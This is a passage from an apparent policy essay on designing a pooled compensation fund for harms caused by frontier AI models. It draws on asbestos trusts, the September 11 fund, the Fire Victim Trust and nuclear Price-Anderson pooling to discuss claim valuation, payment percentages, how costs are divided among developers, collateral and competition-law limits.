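- If the fund pays each claimant in proportion to the probability, it pays $30,000 to everyone. The total is right, but the people who were really harmed receive less than a third of their losses.

The presumption works best when the failure probably harmed most of the claimants, or when the fund has plenty of money. If the fund is short of money, paying 700 unrelated claims would leave less for other victims. Proportional payment is then a better compromise, though it would be hard to explain to a patient who had lost a leg.

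### Evidence in the developers' logs

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a brief for the model bill, argues that victims "can't prove what they can't see." A developer's logs may record what a user asked, what the model did and whether a safety filter was triggered. Internal tests may show whether the developer already knew about the problem. Under strict liability, claimants would need the tests less because they would not have to prove carelessness, but they would still need the logs to connect their injuries to a model.

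SB 53 gives claimants little help with evidence. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, but the reports to the state are exempt from California's public records law. Developers that redact safety documents before publishing them must keep the unredacted versions for five years, but this rule does not cover a model's ordinary logs.

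The model bill would give people six years to sue after they discovered an injury, or should have discovered it, but it includes no duty to preserve evidence. Under these rules, a developer could delete the uncensored version of a 2026 document in 2031. Someone who discovered an injury in 2032 could still sue as late as 2038, seven years after the deletion.

A fund could make preserving evidence a condition of membership. Keeping every conversation for decades would endanger users' privacy and attract thieves, so the rules could set a short retention period for ordinary chats and a longer one for old model versions, safety tests and records of agents with access to important systems. Once a member learned of a serious incident, it would have to keep all related records. An outside custodian could hold copies and keep them from rivals.

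The fund also needs a rule for missing records. Under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume that its product was defective if it refuses. The directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Tran sees it as part of a wider movement to ease claimants' burden of proof. A fund could similarly presume that a model contributed to the harm if its developer had destroyed the logs.

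That presumption protects the claimant but may not deter developers from deleting logs. If the logs would have proved a $5 billion claim, a developer that deletes them is no worse off when the fund presumes they would have proved it. To deter deletion, the penalty must exceed what the developer could gain from it. For example, the fund could recover the whole payout from that developer, even if its rules normally capped how much it could recover.

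Openly released models need a different rule. Anyone can run them on their own computers, so the developer may never have had the relevant logs, and it would be unfair to treat missing logs as evidence against the developer.

### When a criminal misused the model

A developer may argue that a criminal, not its model, caused the harm. American courts sometimes accept such arguments, though less readily when the crime was foreseeable. The model bill has no express rule on misuse. The leading example of AI harm in the institute's brief is help with a bioweapon, so the bill would miss much of its purpose if a criminal's involvement automatically ended the developer's liability.

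SB 53 offers a useful limit by excluding the risk from information that is already publicly available in much the same form. A chatbot has probably made little difference if a terrorist copies instructions from it that are also in a library book, but it has probably made the attack possible if it spends weeks finding and correcting the terrorist's mistakes. A fund could require claimants to show that the AI made a material contribution, as in the second case. Otherwise it might have to pay for every fraud in which the criminal used AI to edit an email.

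Once claimants have shown that, the fund can pay them without first determining fault. Deciding whether the developer's safeguards were adequate could take years, and the answer doesn't change a victim's hospital bill. It does affect how the members divide the cost, so they should argue over that question among themselves after the fund has paid.

### Standard amounts or individual awards?

The fund must put a value on each claim. American asbestos trusts usually do this with a schedule of values. A company facing asbestos lawsuits can enter bankruptcy, transfer money and its asbestos liabilities to a trust, and have a court direct present and future claims there. GAO, Congress's audit office, reported in *Asbestos Injury Compensation* (2011) that there were 60 trusts by 2011 and that they had paid about $17.5 billion on 3.3 million claims.

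Most claimants choose an expedited review. They send medical records and evidence of exposure to the company's asbestos, such as a work history or a coworker's testimony. If these meet the trust's criteria, the trust assigns the claim the standard value for that disease. People whose cases don't fit the schedule, or who think their claims are worth more, can choose an individual review, in which the trust considers factors such as pain and dependents and may raise or lower the value.

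An individual review may also consider where the claimant could have sued and how successful the claimant's law firm has been. This is realistic, since the review replaces a lawsuit, but two people with the same illness can then receive different amounts because one hired a more successful firm. An AI fund need not copy this practice.

Asbestos trusts were able to pay about 461,000 claims in 2010 in large part because they use schedules of standard payments and review only 2 to 3 percent of claims individually. Reviewing a million identity theft claims individually, at ten hours each, would take 5,000 people a year. An AI fund would need standard amounts for losses like these.

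Asbestos trusts could write their payment schedules in advance because doctors already knew the diseases. A Senate bill for a single national asbestos fund, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Asbestos Litigation*, listed nine disease categories with awards from $25,000 to $1.1 million. Nobody can make a similar list of AI injuries before an accident. An AI fund's founders could instead set principles, such as covering medical costs and lost wages, and let the trustees publish amounts once they know what the injuries are.

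Individual awards make more sense for deaths and severe injuries. The original September 11th Victim Compensation Fund, which Congress created eleven days after the 2001 attacks, did not require claimants to prove that an airline had been careless. Feinberg, who ran the fund and later decided claims against BP, estimated what each person killed would have earned, then added $250,000 for the death and $100,000 for a spouse and for each dependent. He subtracted life insurance and certain other benefits.

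Suppose a victim with a spouse and two children would have provided another $1.5 million to the household. The fund would add $550,000 for the death, spouse and children, then subtract the family's $400,000 in life insurance, for an award of $1.65 million. The family of someone who earned five times as much could receive millions more. Courts normally calculate damages this way, but many families resented the suggestion that one victim's life was worth more than another's. Feinberg later said that Congress should give every family the same amount if it created such a fund again.

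An AI fund that ran short of money would have a stronger reason than the September 11 fund had to limit how much awards vary with victims' earnings. The September 11 fund drew on the Treasury without a fixed limit, so a large award to a banker's family did not reduce the award to a dishwasher's. In a private fund short of money, a large award would leave less for other claimants. The trustees could cap the earnings they count when calculating awards and still pay medical costs in full.

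### Sharing too little money fairly

A fund values each claimant's loss and then pays a share of it, called the payment percentage. GAO reported that the percentages in asbestos trusts' rules ranged from 1.1 to 100, with a median of 25. Some are still very low; the Celotex Asbestos Trust, for example, has paid 7 percent since June 2023.

The trustees have to choose this percentage before they know the total, as happened after the *Prestige* spill. Suppose a fund has $20 billion and faces $30 billion of early claims and later another $20 billion. If the trustees knew this, they would pay everyone 40 percent. But if they expect only $10 billion of late claims, they will pay the early claimants 50 percent, or $15 billion. That leaves $5 billion for the late claimants, who receive 25 percent. A person with a $100,000 loss gets $50,000 by claiming early or $25,000 by claiming late.

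The first asbestos trust, set up by the building products company Johns-Manville in 1988, made a worse mistake by settling its early claims at full value. By March 1990 it had received more than 150,000 claims, about 50% more than the highest forecast, and had settled about 22,000 of them for an average of $42,000. It ran out of cash that July, and a judge stopped nearly all payments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Manville Trust for Asbestos Victims to Get Cash Infusion* (1990).

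In 1992 an appeals court rejected a plan to rescue the Manville Trust. More than 150,000 people were still waiting, and only those in extreme hardship had received anything since 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Court Rejects Settlement for Manville Trust* (1992). In December 1994 a judge approved a new plan that started payments at 10 cents on the dollar.

Even a rate of 10 percent proved too high. Lederer (2005) told a Senate committee that the trust cut the rate to 5 percent in June 2001 because claims had increased. A claim worth $42,000 would have brought $4,200 before the cut and $2,100 after it. By September 2005 the trust had received more than 690,000 claims.

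Staged payments reduce this danger. The trustees start with a percentage they could afford even if late claims were high, then pay everyone more once they have better information. In the example, they might first pay early claimants 30 percent, which would cost $9 billion and leave $11 billion. The table compares the results for late claimants, ignoring any interest the fund earns.

| Late claims | Equal percentage for everyone | Late claimants' share if early ones get 50% at once | Late claimants' share if early ones get 30% first |
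|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| $20 billion | 40% | 25% | 40% |
| $40 billion | 28.6% | 12.5% | 27.5% |

If late claims come to $20 billion, the trustees can use the remaining $11 billion to bring everyone to 40 percent, with $3 billion going to early claimants and $8 billion to late ones. If late claims reach $40 billion, the first payment was slightly too high, but late claimants lose about one percentage point instead of 16.

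The Fire Victim Trust, which compensates people who lost homes or relatives in PG&E's earlier wildfires, began by paying 30 percent of each approved claim in March 2021 (*Pro Rata Announcement*, 2021). It raised the share to 45 percent in 2022, partly because more claims had given it better information, and to 70 percent in 2024. The Fire Victim Trust (2026) reports a final increase to 71.25 percent on October 14, 2026. It had valued the claims at $19.57 billion. If it had started at 75 percent, it would have run out of money before everyone received an equal share.

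The Fire Victim Trust had an easier task than an AI fund would. Everyone knew which homes had burned, and most claimants had to file by February 2021. Much of the uncertainty was about how much the known claims and the trust's PG&E shares were worth. An AI fund could face new claims for many years, so its trustees would have to hold some money back for longer.

The September 11 fund faced that kind of delay when Congress reopened it in 2011 for people who had become ill, many of them after breathing dust at the attack sites. This time Congress capped the funding. In February 2019 the fund announced that it would pay only 50 percent of the usual amount on pending claims and 30 percent on later ones. Five months later Congress promised enough money to keep the fund open until 2090 and restore the lost amounts.

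The VCF (2026) reports 3,954 new claims in the first five months of 2026, almost 25 years after the attacks, and a total of $18.02 billion awarded to date. An AI fund's trustees could not assume that a legislature would rescue late claimants in the same way.

Paying in stages makes injured people wait, which can cause serious hardship. The Fire Victim Trust therefore began offering preliminary payments of up to $25,000 in November 2020, before it had fully evaluated claims. An AI fund could do the same and subtract the money from later payments. It should base the amount on each claimant's likely loss to avoid overpaying. If it advanced $25,000 on a $40,000 claim and everyone's final share was 40 percent, that claimant would have received $9,000 too much, and the fund would probably never get it back.

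### Who should approve the percentage?

To change the payment percentage, an asbestos trust's trustees generally need approval from both an advisory committee for present claimants and the representative for future claimants. Claimants' lawyers commonly sit on the advisory committee, and they have a financial incentive to raise the percentage. Suppose a firm has 10,000 early claims worth $50,000 each and keeps a third of what its clients receive. Raising the payment from 40 to 50 percent would bring the clients another $50 million, of which the firm would keep almost $17 million. The firm earns nothing from money the trust saves for people it doesn't represent.

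Critics argue that these lawyers have also made it too easy to win claims. Overlawyered's *Asbestos litigation* (2008) blames them for rules at the Manville trust that required little proof of injury or of exposure to the company's products. Overlawyered campaigns against what it considers excessive litigation, so its account is partisan. The trust did run out of money, and inflated claims may have contributed, but the original forecasts were also much too low, and asbestos had made a great many people ill.

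The evidence on dishonest claims is mixed. None of the trust officials GAO interviewed about their audits said the audits had found fraud. But each trust checked claims against its own rules, so it could miss a claimant who told different trusts different stories. In 2014 a federal bankruptcy judge examined 15 lawsuits against Garlock, a gasket maker, and found that in all 15 the claimants' lawyers had withheld evidence of exposure to other companies' asbestos. The cases were not a random sample, but they suggest that audits should compare claims across funds and courts.

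Excluding the lawyers altogether would be a mistake, because they know the evidence well and few seriously ill claimants have time to argue with trustees. *Asbestos Bankruptcy Trust Distribution Plans* (2006) points out that the lawyers also disagree among themselves over how to divide the money, because some firms represent only people with cancer while others have mostly less serious cases. An AI fund could let the lawyers advise on procedure but not vote on a percentage that affects their fees.

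The representative for future claimants should keep a veto over increases. American law gives those claimants little other protection, since they have no say in the 75 percent vote needed to approve an asbestos trust, according to JD Supra. One representative may not be enough. In the bankruptcy of the talc producer Imerys, a court required a separate representative for an Italian company's claimants because its talc had reached a different group of people around the world (summarized in ABI's *§ 524(g)*). People injured by AI in countries with little influence over the fund might also need their own representative.

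Some asbestos trusts reserve 80 percent or more of each year's available money for cancer and other serious diseases, so that many minor claims cannot use up the year's money. An AI fund could similarly reserve a share for deaths and physical injuries before paying companies for lost sales.

### Appeals, waivers and other sources of money

Claimants need a way to challenge a low valuation. Someone who rejects an asbestos trust's offer can usually go to arbitration and then sue the trust. The September 11 law offered a hearing but no appeal to a court. Barring appeals made decisions quicker but placed great trust in one official, Feinberg, who normally had 120 days to decide a claim. In an AI fund financed by the potential defendants, claimants should be able to get a review by someone who did not make the first decision, and then go to court.

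The payment percentage must apply to court awards too. If a claimant could accept 40 percent from the trustees or win 100 percent in court, almost everyone would sue, and the fund would spend its money on lawyers and on the claimants whose cases finished first. A court should be able to raise the valuation of a claim from $100,000 to $150,000, but the fund would then pay 40 percent of the new amount, or $60,000, as it would for any other claim.

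The September 11 fund also required people to give up most rights to sue, including the right to sue the airlines, when they filed a claim. They didn't yet know their exact award, although published tables gave them an estimate. About 97 percent of the families of people who died took part. For many, this was a reasonable bargain because the fund paid quickly and in full, while Congress had limited the airlines' liability to their insurance.

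The same waiver would be a much worse deal if an AI fund paid 40 percent. A person with a $100,000 loss would give up the whole claim for $40,000, even if the developer could afford the rest. A fairer waiver would cover only the amount paid, and claimants would sign it only after seeing a final offer. Developers might object that they could then pay into the fund and still face lawsuits. They would have a better case for a full waiver if they promised to pay every claim in full.

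The model bill could complicate even voluntary settlements. Its remedies would override any contrary contract, including terms that limit liability or force people into arbitration. The provision seems mainly aimed at terms customers accept before an accident, but a waiver signed afterward is also a contract, and a court might have to decide whether the bill cancels it. A legislature that wanted both the bill and a fund should state that informed settlements after an accident remain valid.

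Some claimants will have other sources of compensation, such as their own insurer or the business that deployed the model. RAND's *Links Between Asbestos Bankruptcy Trusts, Tort Cases Examined* (2011) found no standard system for coordinating trust payments with asbestos lawsuits. The order in which claimants seek compensation can therefore affect how much they receive. If a claimant with a $100,000 loss collects $25,000 from a trust and then wins a lawsuit against another company, a court may reduce the award to $75,000, for a total of $100,000. If the claimant sues first and goes to the trust later, the total may be $125,000.

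An AI fund could require claimants to report payments from other sources and limit the total they receive to their actual loss. It would not need to publish their medical or financial records. Asbestos trusts have resisted requests for such records partly because of the expense, and one spent $1 million on lawyers over a single demand for its files.

### Recovering the money

After paying, the fund can use the claimants' rights to pursue the companies responsible. PG&E's bankruptcy gave the Fire Victim Trust claims against other companies, including tree contractors. After a settlement with one of them, Davey Tree, the trust made its last increase to its payment percentage. The increase was 1.25 percentage points, or about $245 million on $19.57 billion of claims. But the money came more than six years after the trust began, so an AI fund should not count on such recoveries when it sets its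 first payment percentage.

An AI fund might try to recover money from an outside developer, a member that ignored a known danger, or a business that switched off an AI model's safeguards. The model bill would exempt that business from strict liability but not from an ordinary negligence claim. It would also void contracts that make customers cover a frontier developer's liability under the bill. The fund could therefore recover from a customer for the customer's own carelessness, but not simply because it had signed the developer's standard terms.

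If the responsible developer has little money left, the fund and claimants could compete for it. Suppose the fund has paid $20 billion of $50 billion in claims, and the developer has $10 billion left. Claimants are still owed $30 billion, and the fund seeks to recover its $20 billion. If they share the money in proportion to what they are owed, claimants get $6 billion and the fund gets $4 billion. If the fund then returns its share to the other members, claimants will have recovered 52 percent of their losses. If the rules put claimants first, they get the full $10 billion and recover 60 percent.

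## Who decides what each developer pays?

A fund rarely recovers everything it pays out, and its members must cover the rest. Because the members compete, each has a reason to favor a formula that charges its rivals a larger share.

### Before or after the accident

Members can pay in advance, through regular contributions that build up a reserve, or after an accident, through a retrospective call. A reserve is available on the day of the accident, even if a developer that helped build it has since gone bankrupt. But members can't invest that money in their own businesses. Suppose the reserve is $40 billion and earns 4 percent a year in government bonds, while members expect to earn 10 percent by investing in their businesses. Holding the reserve would cost them $2.4 billion a year in lost profit. If there is a 1 percent chance each year that the fund will need the whole sum, losses average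 $400 million a year, which is all that members would expect to pay if the fund relied on calls instead.

This cheaper arrangement leaves claimants with the risk that members can't pay, because the fund calls for money just after an AI disaster, when customers may be leaving and lenders are nervous. Calls also do less to encourage care than annual contributions, which a fund can raise for a reckless member before anyone is hurt. A sensible compromise would be a reserve large enough for emergency payments and the first year of claims, with calls for anything beyond that.

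### Four ways to divide the bill

The table divides an annual contribution of $1 billion among five imaginary developers. A and B have the most customers. C trains very large models but sells little. D and E are both small, but D is careful and E is careless. The bills are in millions of dollars.

| Developer | Equal division | Revenue | Computing power | Assessed risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 400 | 250 | 200 |
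| B | 200 | 300 | 200 | 300 |
| C | 200 | 150 | 400 | 250 |
| D | 200 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| E | 200 | 50 | 50 | 200 |

Equal division is the easiest to check, and it favors large companies. It also rewards mergers. If A and B combined, four firms would remain, and the merged company would owe $250 million instead of $400 million.

A revenue formula charges less to small firms and to developers like C that don't have many customers yet. Accountants can audit the revenue of a company that sells only AI, but Google also uses AI in its search and advertising businesses and could argue for years about how much of their revenue to count. A developer that gave its models away would owe almost nothing, however much damage the models could do.

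Computing power is a better guide to what a model can do. Trout's early proposal for government insurance, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, uses "effective compute," the number of calculations in a training run multiplied by a factor for the efficiency of the algorithms. Without that factor, a developer that found a better algorithm could build a more capable model and pay no more. But training compute does not measure a developer's safeguards or how many people will use the model.

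Assessed risk is the only formula that charges E more than D, so it is the only one that gives E a reason to become more careful. It is also the hardest to apply, because someone has to inspect E's systems and defend a judgment that E will dispute.

### Why the members should not decide alone

None of the four formulas is the cheapest for more than two of the five developers. Suppose each developer has one vote, supports whichever of two formulas gives it the lower bill, and abstains when the bills are equal. Revenue would beat equal division by three votes to two, and equal division would beat assessed risk by two to one. Assessed risk would beat computing power by three to two, and computing power would beat revenue by two to one. Every formula would lose to one of the others, so the result would depend on the order in which the board held the votes.

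Letting developers set the figures at their discretion would be more dangerous than letting them vote on the formula. If A, B, C and D raised E's assessed share from 20 to 30 percent, E would owe another $100 million and the other four together would owe $100 million less. Even if they sincerely believed that E was dangerous, they would also be weakening a competitor, and a large enough charge could drive it out of the market.

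The members could also divide the contributions fairly but set the total too low, leaving claimants short. Self-interest and optimism would both push them toward a low total. In his 2024 article on the lessons of nuclear power, Trout argues that the most successful developers are probably those that most underestimate the risks. He compares this to the winner's curse, in which the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value. A board of frontier developers might therefore contain the people least likely to set an adequate charge.

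Trout suggests either regulating premiums or using a mutual to stop a monopoly insurer from overcharging. A fund that every frontier developer had to join would need regulation even if it were a mutual, because the developers would own it and might charge themselves too little. The founding deed could fix the formula, outside assessors could supply the figures, and independent trustees could approve the bills, with appeals going to an arbitrator. Members could propose a new formula, but only for future years, before anyone knew which of them would have an accident.

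AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), a proposal for AI catastrophe bonds, offers one way to set each developer's payment. Developers would pay a base rate plus a surcharge based on a "Catastrophic Risk Index," which an industry consortium or standards authority could compile from the work of independent testing organizations such as METR and Apollo Research. For a pooled fund, a consortium would be a poor choice because it would again give members control over one another's payments. The fund should pay the testing organizations itself and choose which developer each one examines, since pollution auditors in Gujarat reported far more honestly under a similar arrangement.

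### Equal bills for every reactor

Under American law on nuclear accidents, the companies that pay have almost no say in what they owe. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 and in 2024 extended it to the end of 2065. When an accident harms the public, the damaged plant's own liability insurance pays first. American Nuclear Insurers sells at most $500 million of this coverage per site. If the damage exceeds that, the owners of all the large reactors in the country owe a retrospective premium, even if they had nothing to do with the accident. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the current amounts for the 95 reactors in the system.

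| Source of money | Limit | Total for one accident |
|---|---|---|
| The site's own insurance | $500 million | $0.5 billion |
| Retrospective premiums | $158.0 million per reactor | $15.0 billion |
| 5 percent surcharge on those premiums | $7.9 million per reactor | $0.8 billion |

The owners owe the surcharge only if a court decides that claims may exceed the first two sources. The three sources total about $16.3 billion. The limit on premiums rises with inflation every five years, and the total also changes as reactors join or leave the system.

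An accident that did $5 billion of damage would leave $4.5 billion for the reactor owners to pay, or about $47 million per reactor. They would pay it over two years, because the law limits premiums to $24.7 million a year per reactor, or about $2.3 billion a year from all 95 reactors. Collecting the maximum from every reactor would take more than six years. The Congressional Research Service points out that the annual limit protects the owners' finances but could delay compensation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* adds that once payments pass 15 percent of the available money, a federal court must approve a plan for which claims to pay first.

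The industry owes nothing above the cap. Congress has committed to consider further relief, but the act does not identify a source of money for it. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that damages to the public from the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, have exceeded $90 billion. The American limit for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion, because the industry would owe a separate set of premiums for each reactor. If a single reactor did $100 billion of damage, the system would cover about 16 percent of it.

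The law and federal regulations fix the size of the bill, the number of payers and the cap, and a court decides whether the surcharge applies. This protects utilities from their rivals, because no board of utilities votes on the amounts and so none can persuade the others to make a competitor pay more. But the owner of the worst-run reactor owes as much as the owner of the best-run one, so the system depends on regulators, inspectors and the first layer of insurance to encourage care. Critics call the cap an unjustified subsidy because it protects the industry from the full cost of a major accident.

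Supporters reply that the system gives victims a secure source of compensation at little cost to taxpayers. No accident has yet been large enough to test that claim. The most expensive so far, at Three Mile Island, cost about $71 million in claims and legal expenses, which the plant's insurance covered in full. Nobody has ever had to collect the retrospective premiums.

Even with a mechanical formula, people can disagree about what to count. Under Price-Anderson, a plant with six small reactors of 120 megawatts each would count as one reactor and owe at most $165.9 million, instead of nearly $1 billion if each counted separately. A planned design with six 77-megawatt reactors would owe no retrospective premium, because each reactor is below the 100-megawatt threshold. If an AI fund charged per model, developers would have a similar reason to describe a family of models as one, or to keep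 each model just under any threshold for payment.

### Rewarding honest estimates of risk

The government also used to charge nuclear operators a fee for its promise to cover losses, and it set the fee by multiplying a plant's maximum power by a fixed number. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* criticizes this as crude because an operator could reduce the fee only by designing a less powerful plant. The paper proposes a fee that depends on experts' estimates of the danger.

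A developer would pay the government before each training run above a certain amount of effective compute. In return, the government would cover catastrophes too large for private insurance. An agency such as the Department of Homeland Security would estimate how much harm different disasters would do. A regular survey, perhaps yearly, of independent experts, insurers, government agencies and developers would estimate how likely those disasters were. A developer that had skipped the latest survey could not start a new frontier training run.

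Developers know the most about their own systems, but they also have the most reason to understate the danger. Trout would therefore reward respondents with the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule that Prelec published in 2004. Each respondent gives an estimate and also predicts how the other respondents will answer. An answer earns points if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

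score for an answer = ln(actual share of respondents ÷ predicted share)

Suppose the survey asks whether the yearly chance of a disaster is below 1 percent or at least 1 percent. Respondents predict on average that 25 percent will choose the higher range, but 40 percent do. Everyone who chose the higher range scores ln(40/25), or 0.47, and everyone who chose the lower range scores ln(60/75), or −0.22. The full method uses a geometric average of the predictions and gives extra points for predicting accurately.

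Respondents can expect to score best by answering honestly, because their own opinions are evidence about what others think. An engineer who has seen alarming test results will suspect other respondents have seen similar ones. She will therefore expect the higher answer to be more common than the group predicts, so choosing it gives her the best expected score. This works only if she believes most of the others will answer honestly too.

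The reward also has to outweigh what a developer saves on its fee by underreporting the risk. Suppose a disaster would do $100 billion of damage, and the government sets the fee equal to the expected loss, using the average risk estimate from 100 respondents. A developer that believes the risk is 2 percent but reports 1 percent lowers the average by 0.01 percentage points. This cuts its fee by $10 million, so a bonus of a few thousand dollars would not persuade it to report 2 percent.

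Trout considers making the rewards much larger, or ignoring a developer's own answer when calculating its fee. Under the second option, a developer's answer could not lower its own fee, but reporting a high risk could raise its rivals' fees. Trout expects this temptation to undermine any agreement among developers to understate the danger. But it might lead them to exaggerate the danger instead, which is one reason to follow his suggestion that independent experts make up the vast majority of respondents. He would also fine developers for colluding, reward whistleblowers, and prohibit participants from running their own surveys of experts just before the official one.

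The scoring rule can reward experts for sincere opinions even when those opinions are wrong, so if nearly all of them overlooked the same danger, they could all earn good scores. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing. His sample question covers only the amount of compute, so two developers that trained equally large models would pay about the same unless the survey also covered their safeguards.

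Trout would spend the fees on AI programs in the public interest, including safety research, rather than build up a reserve for claimants. Public money would match developers' contributions to research projects under a formula that favors projects with several backers. The government would add $12 million to a project that received $1 million from each of four developers, but nothing to one that received $4 million from a single developer. A pooled liability fund could use the same survey to set its members' shares but keep the money for the injured.

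### Can insurers price AI safety?

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers can price AI safety well enough to change developers' behavior. The same doubt applies to a pooled fund that sets charges by assessed risk. Cyber insurance premiums depend heavily on a company's size and industry, which are easier to check than its security.

Trout's reply that even crude premiums would restrain developers' activity depends on his view that competition pushes them to release products too quickly and too widely. Insurers can also demand safeguards. Many cyber insurers now require a second login step, and Trout reports that they have begun scanning customers' systems continuously instead of relying on a yearly questionnaire.

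Trout's evidence on total premiums is less persuasive than it looks. In 2017, American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4 percent of their premiums, even though the NotPetya attack caused about $3 billion in insured losses. That suggests they charged enough, but Trout treats a figure below 40 percent as a possible sign of overcharging. He also attributes the result partly to exclusions and limits that kept the worst losses out of the policies. An AI fund could not rely on these, since it would exist to pay for such losses.

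Nuclear insurance provides better evidence. A 1981 study used premiums to infer that insurers expected a serious reactor accident about once in every 400 years of operation, while the leading government estimate was once in 20,000 years. A later review of actual events found that the insurers' estimate was more accurate. American Nuclear Insurers also gives each site an engineering rating that can increase its premium. The available data show that these ratings partly agree with those of the industry's own inspectors and federal regulators, so insurers can sometimes tell a good operator from a bad one even with few accidents to learn from.

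It is less clear that the premiums made nuclear operators more careful. The average premium for a site was about $1.5 million in 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A 1,000-megawatt reactor selling electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour would bring in that much revenue in about a day and a half. A surcharge on such a small premium may matter mainly because it embarrasses the plant's managers.

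Schwarcz and Wolff are probably right about prices for individual developers, at least at first. An AI fund could begin with a formula based on revenue and computing power, and let independent assessors raise or lower each bill by up to 25 percent. The trustees could widen that range if the assessments accurately predicted which developers had serious incidents. Certain failures, such as refusing an inspection, should lead to a fixed penalty, set without estimating risk.

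### When a member cannot pay

Suppose the fund calls on five developers for $40 billion, of which they owe 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 percent. If one is insolvent and the others must cover its share in proportion to their own, their bills can rise sharply.

| Member's share | Original bill | If the 30% firm pays nothing | If the 40% firm pays nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 16.0 | 22.9 | – |
| 30% | 12.0 | – | 20.0 |
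| 15% | 6.0 | 8.6 | 10.0 |
| 10% | 4.0 | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| 5% | 2.0 | 2.9 | 3.3 |

When the 30 percent firm fails, everyone else's bill goes up by 43 percent because the remaining shares add up to only 70 percent. The extra cost might ruin another member. If the 15 percent firm could have paid $6 billion but not $8.6 billion, it would fail too, and the other three would owe $29.1 billion, $7.3 billion and $3.6 billion. Friedman's shared liability would have the same weakness.

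The rules could cap these increases. If no member had to pay more than 125 percent of its original bill, the four solvent firms would owe $35 billion after the 30 percent firm failed. Claimants would then be $5 billion short unless the government made up the difference. The nuclear system puts this risk on the government. Under the regulation reproduced in FindLaw's *Commission guarantee and reimbursement agreements* (2025), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission pays any premium that a reactor owner fails to pay, and the owner must reimburse the Commission.

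A government would take a much larger risk with AI, because one missing payment could be $12 billion instead of $158 million. The member that caused the accident is the most likely to default, since it faces claims, lost customers and the fund's call for payment all at once. The trustees should therefore check every year whether the fund could still collect enough if its largest member caused an accident and paid nothing.

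### Leaving after a loss and joining late

A member that expects a large bill has a reason to resign. The rules should make every member on the day of an accident liable for the resulting calls, even if it leaves the next day, much as NEIL's policies did.

An AI fund needs a longer commitment than that, because a model may cause harm long after its release. If a developer released a model in 2027 and left the fund in 2029, the model might still injure people in 2030. The fund could continue to cover the model for a fixed period after the developer leaves, and keep the developer liable for calls throughout. The first reactor at California's San Onofre plant remains in the nuclear pool although it no longer operates.

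A developer could also try to avoid paying by moving its staff, models and computing contracts to a new company and leaving the debt with the old one. Any company that takes over the models should therefore take on the obligation to pay. Careful members may have a better reason to leave if they are tired of paying for a reckless one. If membership were voluntary, their departure would leave the fund with the riskiest developers and fewer firms to pay the calls, so members' right to leave depends on whether the law requires them to join.

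New developers present the opposite problem. Suppose the founders have built a reserve of $20 billion and a new developer joins with a 5 percent share. If it pays nothing toward the reserve, it benefits from money its competitors supplied. To provide 5 percent of the enlarged reserve, it would have to pay about $1.05 billion, which might be impossible for a young company. The fund could spread the payment over ten years, at about $105 million a year, and excuse the newcomer from calls for accidents that happened before it joined. The existing members should not be able to set a different entry fee for each applicant.

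### Why developers' shares are poor security

The fund can require members to pledge assets that it can sell if they fail to pay. Developers might prefer to pledge their own shares, because this takes no cash out of the business, but the shares would probably lose much of their value just when the fund needed to sell them. AI Frontiers predicts that a disaster large enough to trigger its bonds would cause a sharp fall in AI companies' share prices.

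Suppose the five members pledge $40 billion of their own shares to secure the $40 billion call, and an accident cuts the price of those shares by 60 percent. The fund would then hold only $16 billion of security, and selling so many shares at once could push the price down further. Accepting other AI companies' shares would hardly help, because investors might sell those too. Computer chips and data centers could also lose value if customers stopped using AI.

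Nuclear operators have to prove every year that they could pay their retrospective premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Licensee guarantees of payment of deferred premiums* lists the kinds of proof it accepts:

- a surety bond, in which another company promises to pay if the operator doesn't;
- a letter of credit, which is a similar promise from a bank;
- an arrangement to borrow the money when it is needed;
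- government securities held by a third party;
- a certified financial statement of the operator's cash flow.

The text of the rule on FindLaw requires the cash to be available within three months. A financial statement is reasonable evidence for a utility, because people keep buying electricity after an accident at another company's plant. But an AI developer's income could fall within weeks of a rival's accident if customers or regulators stopped trusting the technology. An agreement to borrow has a similar weakness if the lender can refuse to lend when the developer's finances deteriorate. A surety bond or letter of credit is safer, unless its issuer has also lent heavily to AI developers.

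Government securities are the safest form of security and the most expensive. If each member had to deposit securities worth half its maximum bill, the 30 percent firm would deposit $6 billion, which would cost it $360 million a year at the 6-point difference in returns assumed earlier. If it then failed, the fund would keep the $6 billion and the other four members would have to pay $34 billion instead of $40 billion. Their bills would be about $19.4 billion, $7.3 billion, $4.9 billion and $2.4 billion.

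Catastrophe bonds avoid the problem because investors put up the cash in advance and a separate company holds it in safe assets. But they could replace only a small part of the members' security. AI Frontiers estimates that five developers paying $10 million a year each could support $350 million to $500 million of bonds at first, or about 1 percent of a $40 billion call.

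## What may competing developers share and decide through a fund?

A fund would need its members' revenue figures, failed safety tests and plans for new models to price their risk and check that they can pay. Companies normally keep such information from rivals, and competition law sometimes forbids them to exchange it. It also limits what developers may decide together, even for good safety reasons.

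### Three ways a fund could harm competition

A fund could pass commercially useful information between competitors. Suppose developer B sells $500 million of AI services a month and plans to cut prices by 20 percent because it expects developer A to release a better model. If B learns through the fund that A's model failed a safety test and will be four months late, it can postpone the cut. Customers who bought the same amount would then pay B $400 million more over those four months than they would have at the lower prices.

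Members could also use a fund to limit their products or slow their work. If they all had to wait six months after training a model before releasing it, they might catch some dangerous flaws. But they would also no longer fear that a rival will release first, and that fear is much of the reason they improve their products.

Finally, large members could raise smaller developers' costs or refuse them cover. Safety tests that cost $20 million per model would take 0.1 percent of the revenue of a developer with $20 billion in sales, but 20 percent of the revenue of one with $100 million. Developers of open models, which anyone can download and run, could not meet a rule that required a log of every use. Members may have good grounds to refuse these developers cover, since nobody can recall a published model, but they would also be removing competitors that give their products away.

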